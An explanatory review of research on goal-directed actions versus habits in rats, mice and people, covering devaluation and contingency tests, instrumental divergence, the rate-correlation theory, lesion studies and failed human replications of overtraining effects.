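After each block, participants rated how far their pressing had produced or prevented the reward, on a scale from 100 to −100. In the test blocks of the first experiment, the average ratings for the two main cues were about −29 and −26, so participants as a group had noticed the reversal. But individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of about 66 and 68. In the second experiment, the averages were barely below zero.

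In all three experiments, people who still thought that pressing produced the reward tended to keep pressing. Molinero and colleagues argue that these people were acting in a goal-directed way on a false belief. Someone who wants coins and thinks that pressing earns them has good reason to press. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) that failed devaluation can also lead researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

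The correlation does not prove that the false belief came first. A press earned coins with the same probability in training and in the test, so a person who pressed in every window would have seen nothing change. They could discover the free coins only by sometimes not pressing. A strong habit could therefore have kept some people misinformed by keeping them pressing. Making everyone stop pressing for a few seconds before the test would help, because they would all see what happens when they do not press.

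Molinero and colleagues conclude that people's behaviour remained goal-directed, but they also say that the test may not be sensitive enough to detect habits formed over three days. Their data are consistent with both possibilities. The test only required people to withhold a response, and the researchers cite evidence that people can easily control whether they respond, so an overtrained habit might have existed without affecting the result. The experiments give good reason not to use this version of the test to compare patients with healthy people, at least until someone shows that its scores change with practice.

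### Why the two tests can disagree

Some brain damage affects how rats respond to only one of the two tests, although researchers have often treated devaluation and contingency degradation as interchangeable. Molinero and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to hippocampal structures, or to particular connections in the brain, made rats insensitive to contingency degradation but not to devaluation. According to *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, Corbit and colleagues found that rats with damage to the upper (dorsal) part of the hippocampus still learned an instrumental response normally.

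A rat with this kind of damage would be classed as goal-directed by the devaluation test and habitual by the free-pellet test. The results can differ because the tests require different things. To pass a devaluation test, a rat has to remember what pressing produced, but it doesn't have to know what happens when it doesn't press. To respond to free pellets, it has to keep track of how often pellets arrive without a press and revise what it learned in training. Damage that interferes with this revision could leave the rat still able to use what it originally learned.

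An animal may fail a devaluation test because it has not learned which action earns which food. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, the experimenters swapped the foods that two actions earned, and the rats kept responding at a high rate. The experimenters then fed the rats one of the foods until they were full. Control rats preferred the action that now earned the other food. Rats in which a pathway between the thalamus and the cortex had been disconnected performed both actions about equally, even though they had eaten similar amounts. These rats would have looked habitual to someone who did not know about the swap, but they probably failed the test because they had not learned the new pairings properly.

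The tests also differ in whether the animal receives feedback. Experimenters usually run a devaluation test in extinction, but an animal must receive free rewards to learn that the contingency has changed. Meanwhile, a habit can weaken or the rewards can strengthen a competing behaviour, so a slow decline in pressing is weaker evidence of what the animal knows than a decline in extinction. Pavlovian responses can show the opposite pattern, changing with the outcome's value but not with the contingency.

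Schreiner, Renteria and Gremel (2020), in *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making*, suggest that researchers should restrict their conclusions to the manipulation they performed. Researchers following this advice would call a rat that keeps pressing when given free pellets "insensitive to contingency degradation", and would also devalue the pellets before calling its pressing a habit. This is cumbersome but sensible, because the same animal can be sensitive to one manipulation and not the other.

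### Instrumental divergence

ΔP compares acting with not acting for a single outcome, but animals and people often choose between several actions that can each lead to several outcomes. *Agency and goal-directed choice* (Liljeholm, 2021) describes a measure for such cases called instrumental divergence. It is the difference between the actions' outcome distributions, which give the probability of each outcome after each action.

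The measure uses a standard quantity from information theory, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two actions with outcome distributions T₁ and T₂, let M be the average of the two. Then:

Divergence = ½ Σ T₁(o) log₂[T₁(o)/M(o)] + ½ Σ T₂(o) log₂[T₂(o)/M(o)]

The sums run over all outcomes o. Suppose the left lever gives pellets with a probability of 0.7 and sucrose with a probability of 0.3, and the right lever reverses these probabilities. The average distribution is (0.5, 0.5). For the left lever, the sum is 0.7 × log₂(1.4) + 0.3 × log₂(0.6), or about 0.34 − 0.22 = 0.12. The right lever gives the same value by symmetry, so the divergence is about 0.12 bits. If both levers had the distribution (0.7, 0.3), each would equal the average, so every logarithm and the divergence would be zero. The divergence for two actions reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they have no outcome in common.

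Unlike ΔP, divergence is never negative. On a strict omission schedule, ΔP is −1, but the divergence is 1 bit if holding back counts as one of the two options. The animal completely controls whether the outcome arrives, although it has to hold back to get it.

Divergence also ignores how much the outcomes are worth. Liljeholm describes someone who is equally hungry and thirsty choosing between two places to stay. In the first, one action mostly brings food and the other mostly brings water. In the second, both actions mostly bring food. The two places have the same expected value for now. After a large meal, the person will want water, and only the first place lets them get it reliably by switching actions. Liljeholm argues that theories of goal-directed choice do not capture this difference because they combine what actions cause with what the results are currently worth.

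Divergence also affects what the tests can show. If both levers give the same mixture of pellets and sucrose, devaluing the pellets gives even a goal-directed rat no reason to prefer either lever, so equal responding would not show whether the rat is acting out of habit. Low divergence may also affect whether goal-directed or habitual control develops. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, cite an experiment in which people were more sensitive to devaluation when each action had its own distinct outcome than when the actions shared the same distribution of outcomes. They suggest that working out the consequences of each action is not worth the effort when the consequences are the same.

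#### Do people prefer to have more control?

Mistry and Liljeholm tested whether people value high divergence for its own sake. They asked 24 students to imagine gambling in a casino with four slot machines, which paid out tokens of three colours. Before each block of six plays, the students chose between two rooms with two machines each. In some rooms both machines had the same token probabilities, so the divergence was zero. In others the machines paid out the three colours with probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.7), a divergence of 0.7 bits.

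When the rooms had equal expected payoffs, the students chose the high-divergence room significantly more often than chance. They also seemed willing to give up some winnings for it, since their choices did not differ reliably from chance when the zero-divergence room paid an average of $2.30 a play and the high-divergence room paid $1.95. The money was imaginary, so it was easier to give up, but the students did generally respond to differences in payoff.

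High-divergence rooms also offered a greater variety of tokens, and people might simply like variety. In a second experiment, with another 24 students, the computer alternated between the machines in one room of each pair ("auto-play"), which preserved the variety but removed the control. The students showed no preference for high-divergence rooms on auto-play, but chose high divergence more often when they could play it themselves (p = 0.025). They also preferred playing for themselves more strongly when both rooms had high divergence than when both had zero divergence (p = 0.039).

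The second experiment makes variety an unlikely explanation, although its effects were modest and its sample small. Neither experiment shows that people value control for its own sake. The tokens changed in value every few blocks, always after the students had committed to a room, so a high-divergence room let them respond to the change. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might shrink or disappear if the values stayed fixed.

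Liljeholm summarises a later brain-imaging study by Norton and Liljeholm, in which a model that included divergence as a kind of reward predicted people's choices better than models based only on money. This strengthens the evidence that people consider control when choosing where to gamble. It does not show that their choice of machine is goal-directed, because a person could pick a room for the control it offers and then play the same machine out of habit.

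## How training and brain lesions shift control in animals

In 1982 Christopher Adams tested the prediction that more training strengthens habits. He let some rats earn 100 food pellets by pressing a lever and others earn 500. He then paired the pellets with illness and tested the rats in extinction. This devaluation reduced pressing in the rats that had earned 100 pellets but had no clear effect on those that had earned 500. The result became the standard evidence that overtraining, or practice continued well after an animal has learned the action, turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

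Rats that train for longer also eat more pellets. A rat that has safely eaten 500 pellets may be slower to associate them with illness, so the experimenter has to check that both groups end up rejecting the food.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found a similar effect using satiety. They trained 27 mice to press a lever for a flavoured liquid food, keeping the animals' heads fixed so that researchers could later image the same brain cells over many days. All the mice moved to the same interval schedule, with an average delay of 30 seconds, but some trained on it for two days and others for seven. Before each extinction test, the mice had free access to either the flavour they had earned or another one. Mice with two days of training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned, while those with seven days pressed about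 equally after either flavour.

The same mice then took an omission test, in which food arrived every 20 seconds but any press restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so received less food. The two tests don't always agree, so their agreement here strengthens the case for habit. But seven days is a short time to form a habit, and other animals have trained for far longer without forming one.

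### Ratio and interval schedules

Perez and Dickinson write that the earliest devaluation experiments with rats pressing a lever freely all failed to find goal-directed control. Those experiments used interval schedules. Adams and Dickinson found such control in 1981 with a ratio schedule.

Ratio and interval schedules usually differ in how often food arrives and how likely each press is to produce it. In 1983 Dickinson and his colleagues matched the schedules on each measure separately. To match the likelihood, they trained rats on an interval schedule, measured how likely a press was to produce food, and gave other rats a ratio schedule with the same likelihood. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. In another comparison, they adjusted the interval schedule so that food arrived as often as it did for ratio-trained rats, and again devaluation affected only the ratio-trained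 rats. The interval-trained rats pressed more slowly here, so each of their presses was more likely to produce food. A low chance of food per press therefore can't explain their insensitivity to devaluation.

The schedules still differ in two ways. Interval schedules reward waiting, and pressing faster on them earns little extra reward. Either difference might favour habit, and experiments with two levers helped to separate their effects.

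### Long training without habit

In the 1980s Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats extensively on two actions, each of which earned a different food. When they made one food repulsive, the rats still cut back on the action that had earned it. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites results like this as evidence that long training often fails to make actions habitual.

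Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) compared rats that had a choice during training with rats that did not. One group could press either of two levers, one for grain pellets and the other for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. The other group had one lever, which earned one of the foods on the same kind of schedule, and received the other food free at the same rate. After training, the rats that had been able to choose pressed less for a devalued food, even when tested with one lever at a time. The rats with a single lever pressed about equally whether the earned food or the free food had lost its value.

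Both groups had experienced interval schedules that rewarded pausing, so Perez and Dickinson conclude that rewarding pauses probably isn't what makes interval-trained rats insensitive. The result also suggests that the number of training sessions alone is limited evidence of habit, since having a second action available could keep a rat goal-directed through weeks of practice.

A single action can also remain goal-directed after long training. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone. They were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses. Rats that could press throughout a session had formed habits after about 360 rewarded presses.

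On that schedule, about half the tones ended without a pellet. When the experimenters ensured that every tone included at least one pellet, while controlling the total number of rewarded presses, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once a cue reliably predicts reward. This explanation does not cover every case, because rats formed habits whether or not reward was certain when the cue was the appearance of the lever itself.

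### The rate-correlation theory

Perez and Dickinson offer a different explanation, which turns Dickinson's 1985 proposal about the correlation between responding and reward into a working model. They suppose that a rat divides its recent experience into short samples and remembers the numbers of presses and outcomes in each. Writing b for presses and o for outcomes, with a bar for the average, the correlation is:

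r = Σ(bᵢ − b̄)(oᵢ − ō) / √[Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² × Σ(oᵢ − ō)²]

Suppose the rat remembers four samples, in which it made 2, 4, 6 and 8 presses. If every second press produced food, it received 1, 2, 3 and 4 pellets. Food rose in exact proportion to pressing, so r = 1.

On an interval schedule, the same presses might have produced 1, 2, 1 and 2 pellets. The averages are 5 presses and 1.5 pellets, so the deviations are −3, −1, 1 and 3 for presses, and −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 for pellets. The products of the paired deviations add up to 2, and the squared deviations add up to 20 for presses and 1 for pellets. So r = 2/√20, or about 0.45. The rat still has some evidence that pressing more brings more food, but that evidence is much weaker.

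Now suppose the rat makes exactly five presses in every sample. Every deviation in pressing is zero, so the formula becomes 0/0 and there is no correlation to detect. Real rats are never this regular, but if pressing varies only slightly, chance variation in the food can hide the effect of pressing. The theory explains overtraining by proposing that pressing becomes more regular with practice, so the rat experiences a weaker correlation even though pressing is as necessary as before.

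In the simulations, the model's memory holds 20 samples of 20 seconds each, or 400 seconds in total. Earlier experience also counts, so goal-directed control does not disappear as soon as pressing becomes regular. With equal weights, a current correlation of 0.45 and a past average of 0.85 would give a strength of 0.65.

The habitual process depends instead on how closely outcomes follow presses. In *A theory of actions and habits*, the later, published version of the theory, Pérez and Dickinson make habit strength depend on prediction error, the difference between the outcome the animal receives and the one it predicted. Because the theory adds the two processes together, a rat on an interval schedule can keep pressing steadily after the correlation has weakened.

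The theory also explains why a choice between levers helps. While a rat presses the right lever, it doesn't press the left one and earns no food from it. If the rat's memory holds four samples with 6, 6, 0 and 0 left presses and 2, 1, 0 and 0 outcomes, the correlation between presses and outcomes (r) is about 0.90. A rat that pressed six times in all four samples would have no variation in pressing to learn from.

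#### Evidence for and against the theory

Some of the evidence for Perez and Dickinson's theory would also fit simpler theories. Urcelay and Jonkman reported in 2019 that delaying food by 20 seconds abolished rats' sensitivity to devaluation. Perez and Dickinson's model predicts weaker goal-directed control in this case because the delayed food falls into a later sample than the press that earned it. But a theory that rats learn about an outcome only when it soon follows a press would predict much the same.

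In *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate* (2020), people performed similarly on two kinds of interval schedule that had equivalent correlations but different probabilities of reward. This supports the theory's account of how fast people respond, but it doesn't show that they respond because they want the outcome.

Other results are hard to reconcile with the theory. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* cites experiments by DeRusso and colleagues, who trained mice on fixed or variable intervals. Pressing faster has much the same overall effect on the amount of food under both schedules. Yet with extended training, only the mice on variable intervals became insensitive to devaluation.

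Bouton's experiments with tones raise another difficulty. Rats formed habits when every tone brought food, even though a rat that presses only during the tone gets food when it presses and none when it doesn't, which should keep the correlation between pressing and food strong. The mouse results are also somewhat hard to reconcile with Bouton's own account, in which predictable reward encourages habit, because food on a fixed interval arrives at more predictable times. Predicting whether food will come may affect attention differently from predicting when it will come, but these experiments don't test that.

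### Separating reward rate from the number of rewards

Animals that are rewarded more often usually receive more rewards in total during training. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of reward rate and total number of rewards in three experiments, each with 24 male rats. In the first two, each rat used two levers that earned different foods, with only one lever available at a time. Food became available after an average of 15 seconds in the rich group and 90 seconds in the lean group. All the rats trained for 15 sessions before the experimenters devalued one food by pairing it with illness.

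In the first experiment, both groups spent the same amount of time with the levers, so the rich group earned about 1,400 outcomes and the lean group about 470. In extinction, the lean group pressed less for the devalued food than for the other food, while the rich group showed no reliable difference. These results are only weak evidence that frequent rewards promote habit, because the direct test of whether devaluation affected the groups differently was not significant (p = 0.09).

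In the second experiment, the researchers changed how long each lever was available so that the rich group earned about 470 outcomes and the lean group about 1,400. Both groups were now sensitive to devaluation, with no reliable difference between them. The result of the first experiment therefore did not recur when the rich group earned only as many outcomes as the lean group had earned in that experiment.

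| | About 470 outcomes | About 1,400 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rich schedule, 15-second average | Sensitive (second experiment) | No reliable sensitivity (first experiment) |
| Lean schedule, 90-second average | Sensitive (first experiment) | Sensitive (second experiment) |

The totals differed between groups in both experiments, so groups with the same total can only be compared across experiments. Changing the totals also changed the time spent with the levers. Each lever stayed available for about 1 minute at a time in the rich group and 24 minutes in the lean group, compared with 5 minutes for both groups in the first experiment. The results suggest that frequent rewards lead to habit only when the total is also high, but a single experiment with all four combinations of reward frequency and total would be a better test.

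Perez and Dickinson's explanation of choice does not easily account for the lean group's sensitivity after 1,400 outcomes. Their simulated memory covers less than seven minutes, but these rats could spend 24 minutes on one lever before switching. For most of that time, the memory would contain no period without access to the lever. Hu and colleagues point out that the theory would need a larger memory that could combine separate episodes. Colwill and Rescorla's experiments raise the same issue, because their rats practised the two actions in separate sessions.

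In the third experiment, both levers earned the same food, one on a rich schedule and the other on a lean one. Devaluation reduced pressing on both levers, with a larger effect on the rich one, but rats with the devalued food also kept pressing the rich lever more, relative to their earlier rates. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards strengthen both goal-directed and habitual control. An additive theory allows this because the drop after devaluation and the remaining pressing can both be larger. The rats had stopped eating the pellets by the end of devaluation training, so it is less likely that they kept pressing because they still wanted the food.

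In an earlier experiment that Hu and colleagues discuss, training had almost the reverse of its usual effect. After moderate training, rats were sensitive to devaluation on a 15-second interval schedule but not on a 45-second one. With more training, the rats on the 45-second schedule became sensitive too. Rats may take longer to learn what pressing does when rewards are infrequent, so a rat that seems to have a habit early in training may not have learned enough yet.

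### Reversing a habit

Bouton's evidence that habits can be reversed also bears on whether learning a habit erases an animal's knowledge of what its action causes. Bouton says that Perez and Dickinson assume it does. If so, an overtrained rat should need new training before it can act in a goal-directed way again.

Bouton and colleagues trained rats until devaluation no longer affected their pressing. Some rats then had one session in which pressing earned a different kind of pellet. When the experimenters devalued the original pellet, these rats pressed less in extinction, while rats that had not had this session continued as before. In another experiment, an unexpected meal of unrelated pellets in the home cage just before the test had the same effect, although the meal cannot have taught the rats anything new about what pressing produced. A general loss of appetite does not explain this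 result, because the researchers compared rats that had all eaten the meal but differed in whether the original pellets had been followed by illness.

A change of place can also make a habitual action goal-directed again. Steinfeld and Bouton trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, a little in one chamber and much more in another. They then devalued the pellets by pairing them with illness in both chambers. When tested, the rats' pressing was habitual in the second chamber but goal-directed in the first. In a related experiment, rats' pressing was also goal-directed in a third chamber, where they had never pressed a lever before. The experimenters had paired the pellets with illness there too, so the aversion did not have to carry over from another place.

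Because these tests took place in extinction, the rats' knowledge of what pressing produced must have survived overtraining. Bouton proposes that habit learning suppresses goal-directed control without erasing it, and that the suppression depends largely on the place where the habit formed. Suppression fits the evidence better than erasure does. It also makes habits harder to test for, because a new room or an unexpected feeding before the test could hide a habit that was there the day before.

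### Damage to the prefrontal cortex and striatum

Killcross and Coutureau (2003) damaged either the prelimbic or the infralimbic cortex, two neighbouring regions in the middle of the rat's prefrontal cortex. Each rat then learned two responses and practised one of them for much longer. In undamaged rats, devaluation reduced the briefly trained response but not the overtrained one. It reduced neither response in rats with prelimbic damage and both responses in rats with infralimbic damage.

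Henry Yin and colleagues found a similar contrast in the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. In a 2004 study, they damaged the outer upper part, the dorsolateral striatum, in some rats and the inner upper part, the dorsomedial striatum, in others. They trained the rats to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules and then paired the sucrose with illness. Undamaged rats and rats with dorsomedial damage pressed out of habit, but rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less for the devalued sucrose.

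Rats that already press a lever out of habit cannot show a loss of goal-directed control. In a 2005 study, Yin and colleagues therefore trained rats on two actions for two foods, which normally keeps their behavior goal-directed. Damage to the posterior dorsomedial striatum abolished the rats' sensitivity to both devaluation and contingency degradation. The damage had this effect whether it occurred before or after training, so the region was needed for more than the original learning.

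Permanent damage before training cannot show whether a brain region helps to form a habit or to perform it. Manusky and colleagues therefore used a virus to give cells in the dorsolateral striatum an artificial receptor, so that a drug given before each test would reduce the cells' activity. This meant the mice trained with a working dorsolateral striatum. Inhibiting it made overtrained mice sensitive to both devaluation and omission. Overtrained control mice that received the drug but lacked the receptor remained insensitive, so the drug alone does not explain the change. The evidence was stronger for omission than for devaluation, where the key statistical interaction was only just significant (p = 0.048).

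Bouton describes an experiment by Shipman and colleagues that complicates the prefrontal findings. Temporarily inactivating the prelimbic cortex reduced a moderately trained response but not an extensively trained one, and inactivating the infralimbic cortex did the reverse. Devaluation showed that both responses were goal-directed, so the difference between the regions did not reflect the earlier division between actions and habits. Later experiments suggested that the extensively trained response had become a habit and then reverted to a goal-directed action because the rats were receiving unexpected pellets in another chamber. The infralimbic cortex may therefore matter for well-practised behaviour whether or not that behaviour is habitual.

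### Striatal inflammation and human brain imaging

Damage to the dorsomedial striatum can remove goal-directed control, but inflammation there can increase it. In *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function*, Abiero, Gladding and colleagues (2025) injected a bacterial toxin into the posterior part of this region to inflame it. They then trained 41 rats, 23 of them with inflammation, to press a single lever for sucrose on interval schedules that usually produce habits. After the sucrose was devalued by pairing it with illness, the rats with inflammation pressed less, but the control rats did not. The two groups had earned similar numbers of rewards during training.

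The rats with inflammation also worked harder in a motivation test between training and devaluation. Each reward required five more presses than the last, and these rats kept pressing for longer. Abiero and colleagues argue that greater motivation can't explain the rats' goal-directed behaviour, because it usually speeds up habit formation. However, the motivation test was itself a kind of ratio schedule, which might have encouraged goal-directed control, and the rats with inflammation had more experience of it. Testing devaluation before motivation would remove this possibility.

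The researchers suspected astrocytes, cells that support neurons and influence their activity. Astrocytes were more numerous in the inflamed tissue, and their number correlated with how selectively the rats responded. In a separate experiment, activating a signalling pathway in these cells abolished sensitivity to devaluation. The dorsomedial striatum's effect on behaviour therefore depends on how its activity changes, so calling it "the goal-directed region" is too simple. Lesion studies show only what happens when the region stops working.

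In people, the posterior putamen corresponds roughly to the dorsolateral striatum in rodents. Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, scanned 199 people as they learned to swipe left or right for gold or silver coins. They then made one type of coin worthless and recorded which way people swiped in a test without feedback. They classified people as goal-directed if at least about 65% of their swipes were for the valuable coin, and everyone else as habitual.

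Patterns of activity in the left posterior putamen during training predicted this later classification with about 63% accuracy in the 108 people used to develop the method. The method was then tested on 36 healthy people and 55 psychiatric patients not used to develop it. Given one goal-directed and one habitual person picked at random from the same group, it would correctly identify which was which about 67% of the time for the healthy people and 74% for the patients, compared with 50% by guessing.

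People who knew which swipe earned which coin were more likely to be goal-directed, so some people in the habitual group may not have learned these pairings. The researchers had excluded people who did not choose the valuable coins when they could see them, but that shows only that the rest understood what the coins were worth. The prediction remained above chance after the researchers adjusted for task-related and personal differences, but Johri and colleagues say their results do not show that the putamen causes either kind of control. The results are most useful as a sign that the rodent findings may carry over to people.

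### What a double dissociation shows

In a double dissociation, damage to one brain region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. This pattern helps rule out the possibility that one ability suffers more from any damage because it is more demanding. Researchers often describe the prefrontal and striatal findings in rats as double dissociations between goal-directed control and habit.

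Infralimbic or dorsolateral damage made rats more sensitive to the value of the food than undamaged rats with the same training. General confusion or poor memory would not do that. The effect is much easier to explain if overtrained rats still know what pressing produces but something in the intact brain prevents them from using that knowledge. Bouton's experiments with surprise and changes of place support the same conclusion in animals without brain damage.

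The tests measure goal-directed control and habit as high and low scores on the same tasks, so a single system could produce both lesion results if one region increased the influence of an outcome's value and another reduced it. The lesions show that different brain regions have opposite effects on behaviour. Claiming that one region stores stimulus–response associations and the other stores knowledge of outcomes requires separate evidence, such as showing that a particular cue triggers the response and that damage to the first region removes this effect.

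A double dissociation also does not show how two processes would combine. If their effects add together, removing the goal-directed process should slow pressing even when the food is still valuable, unless the habitual process compensates. If they compete and only one controls pressing at a time, removing the goal-directed process might leave the rate of pressing unchanged. Sensitivity to devaluation would disappear in both cases, so researchers would also need to compare how fast rats with and without the lesion press for food they still want.

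## Testing people after short and long training

Long training makes rats less sensitive to devaluation in at least some experiments, but for decades nobody had shown the same effect in people. *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) reported the first demonstration, using a task modelled on the ones for rats. Many later studies relied on this result, but several groups have since failed to reproduce it.

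### The original experiment

Tricomi and her colleagues recruited 32 people who liked chocolate and corn chips, asked them to fast for at least six hours, and trained them in a brain scanner. An abstract image on the screen signalled whether M&M's or Fritos corn chips were available, and a highlighted square showed which button to press for that food. People could press as often as they liked, but the food was on an interval schedule with an average delay of ten seconds. Each successful press produced a picture of the food, and after the scan people ate what they had earned.

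Half of them had two eight-minute sessions on one day. The other half had four sessions a day for three days, six times as much practice. Each person then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant and went back into the scanner for a three-minute extinction test. The researchers excluded one outlier, which left 16 people in the one-day group and 15 in the three-day group.

The one-day group pressed less for the food they had just filled up on, while the three-day group pressed about equally for both foods. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, with or without the outlier. The average pleasantness rating of the eaten food fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a difference in satiety did not seem to explain the result.

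The scans showed that part of the posterior putamen responded more strongly to the images as training went on. This fits the findings in rodents, but it does not show that the people with the strongest response were the ones who ignored the food's value.

### Attempts to reproduce the effect

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five experiments, none of which showed that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation.

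In the first two experiments, people pressed a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock or noise on the left or right side of the body. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode or removed one earpiece, so people no longer had any reason to respond to the signal for that side. In the shock experiment, responses to that signal fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% for the signal for the side still connected. In the third experiment, people earned several kinds of coin, some of which later took points away. The last two experiments repeated the snack task outside a scanner, one in New York and the other in Amsterdam, where popcorn replaced the corn chips.

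| Task | People | Practice compared | Bayes factor for no effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Avoiding a noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per image | 4.04 |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | 3.96 |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | 3.71 |

The first two Bayes factors are close to 1, so those experiments provide little evidence either way. The other three are moderate evidence against an effect. People in the longer training did a substantial amount of practice. In New York, the three-day group averaged 8,642 presses, compared with 1,897 in the one-day group. But de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit, so three days may be too short.

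In the snack experiments, the experimenters told people at the start of every day that they did not have to keep pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day, so her one-day group heard it shortly before the test and her three-day group heard it two days before. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this difference is minor, but it could have produced Tricomi's original result without any habit.

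In the last test of the Amsterdam experiment, people chose the snack they would rather work for and were told to respond only to its image. Each image appeared 27 times, for less than a second each time. On average, people pressed about 22 times for the snack they preferred and fewer than three times for the other, and three days of practice made no difference. In the earlier test, people may therefore have sometimes pressed for the unwanted snack because they were unsure what the experimenters wanted. The clear instruction may also have helped people suppress a habit.

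Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty then joined Pool, Gera and colleagues in a larger study. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (2022) reports results from 306 people in five samples at four laboratories. The researchers had preregistered the main analysis, meaning they had recorded their plan for it in advance. In all five samples, devaluation reduced pressing for the devalued food more than for the other food, but the amount of training did not significantly change this effect in any sample (p values from 0.24 to 0.66).

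Pool and colleagues also combined their results with earlier ones from the same task. The standardised effect of devaluation was 0.54 after one day of training and 0.41 after three. The difference was in the direction that Tricomi had found but was not significant (p = 0.23). Longer training could still have a small effect, but one much smaller than in the original experiment.

All these replications took place outside a scanner. Scanners are noisy and can be stressful, and stress may encourage habits, so Gera and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment inside one. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, the new results were almost identical to those of the multisite study. The scanner therefore probably doesn't explain why the original experiment succeeded.

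### Fast habits or failed devaluation

On average, then, people seemed to be goal-directed after both one day and three. Pool and colleagues drew a different conclusion when they looked at individuals, in an exploratory analysis that they had not preregistered. They gave each person a score:

Score = (change in pressing for the valued food) − (change in pressing for the devalued food)

Each change is the rate of pressing in the test minus the rate at the end of training. Suppose a man presses three times a second for each food at the end of training. In the test he still presses three times a second for the valued food but only once a second for the devalued one. His score is the change for the valued food minus the change for the devalued one, which is 0 − (−2) = 2. If he had not changed his pressing, his score would be 0.

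A statistical model fitted the scores best when it divided people into two clusters. The researchers called the 94 people with clearly positive scores outcome-sensitive and the 212 with scores around zero outcome-insensitive. The outcome-insensitive cluster included 101 of the 149 people with one day of training (68%) and 111 of the 157 with three days (71%). Gera and colleagues found a similar pattern, with most people in both training groups insensitive.

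Both teams inferred that the task creates habits very quickly. If most people already have a habit after one day, two more days of practice can't change much. Pool and colleagues suggest that the interval schedule may be the cause, since interval schedules encourage habits in rats. On this account, the sensitivity in the group averages comes from a minority of people.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues object that habits should get stronger with repetition, so a good test should detect a stronger habit after three days of practice than after one. This expectation is reasonable, but it does not refute the idea that habits can form quickly. A person who ignores the food's value after one day already scores zero, so a stronger habit would not lower the score further.

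More seriously, they think that most of the people in the insensitive cluster were still pressing because they wanted the food. Someone who has just eaten a bowl of corn chips knows they won't have to eat the chips they earn in the test. They may want some for later, or think that a high total counts as doing well. They may also have told the experimenter they were full only because they wanted to finish or were embarrassed to eat more. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite an experiment in which smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted kept working for cigarettes, knowing they would want them again soon.

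Pool and colleagues had checked whether people liked a food less after eating it, and on average they did. But an average can fall a long way even if some people's ratings don't change. Suppose ten people rate a snack at 4 on a scale from −5 to 5. After they all eat it, five rate it at −4 and the other five still rate it at 4, so the average falls to 0.

In de Wit's New York experiment, people ate about 40 grams of the devalued snack on average, but individual amounts ranged from 2 to 144 grams. Someone who stopped after 2 grams may not have eaten enough to devalue it. The one-day and three-day groups ate similar amounts, so comparing them would not reveal this problem.

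### A devalued outcome that costs money

In July 2026, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues published an experiment that replaced the snacks with money. They tested 123 students and excluded 16 who could not say which image went with which outcome. Of the remaining 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three.

The training was close to Tricomi's and used the same interval schedule, but presses earned pictures of diamonds or gold bars. Both added equally to the students' pay, which could reach €15. The one-day group completed two blocks of training and the three-day group twelve.

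After training, the students read that one of the outcomes, such as gold, would now reduce their money. They rated how pleasant they found each outcome and then took an extinction test. Losing money is unpleasant however much someone has eaten, and people have no reason to collect a money-losing outcome for later use.

#### Preregistered analyses

The researchers predicted that the amount of training would make no difference, and they found no significant effect (p = 0.166). Both groups pressed much less for the outcome that now cost money. The Bayes factor for no effect was only 1.62, which is weak evidence that the amount of training made no difference.

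They also predicted that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed cluster, but two clusters again fitted the scores best, with 71 people in the more sensitive one and 36 in the less sensitive one. The less sensitive cluster made up 34% of the sample, compared with 69% in the multisite study.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the statistical model sets a new boundary between clusters in each data set. Most people in the less sensitive cluster had positive scores, and their average score was about the same as in the *sensitive* clusters of the earlier studies. By the standards of those studies, even fewer than 34% of these students looked habitual. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues kept the label "outcome-insensitive" for consistency but say that "low" and "high" sensitivity would be more accurate.

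Students who trained for longer tended to be more sensitive. The less sensitive cluster included 24 of the 55 students with one day of training (44%) but 12 of the 52 with three days (23%), a significant difference (p = 0.041). If habits had formed on the first day and stayed, the two proportions should have been similar. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that students who had practised for longer knew the task better and were less confused by the message about losing money.

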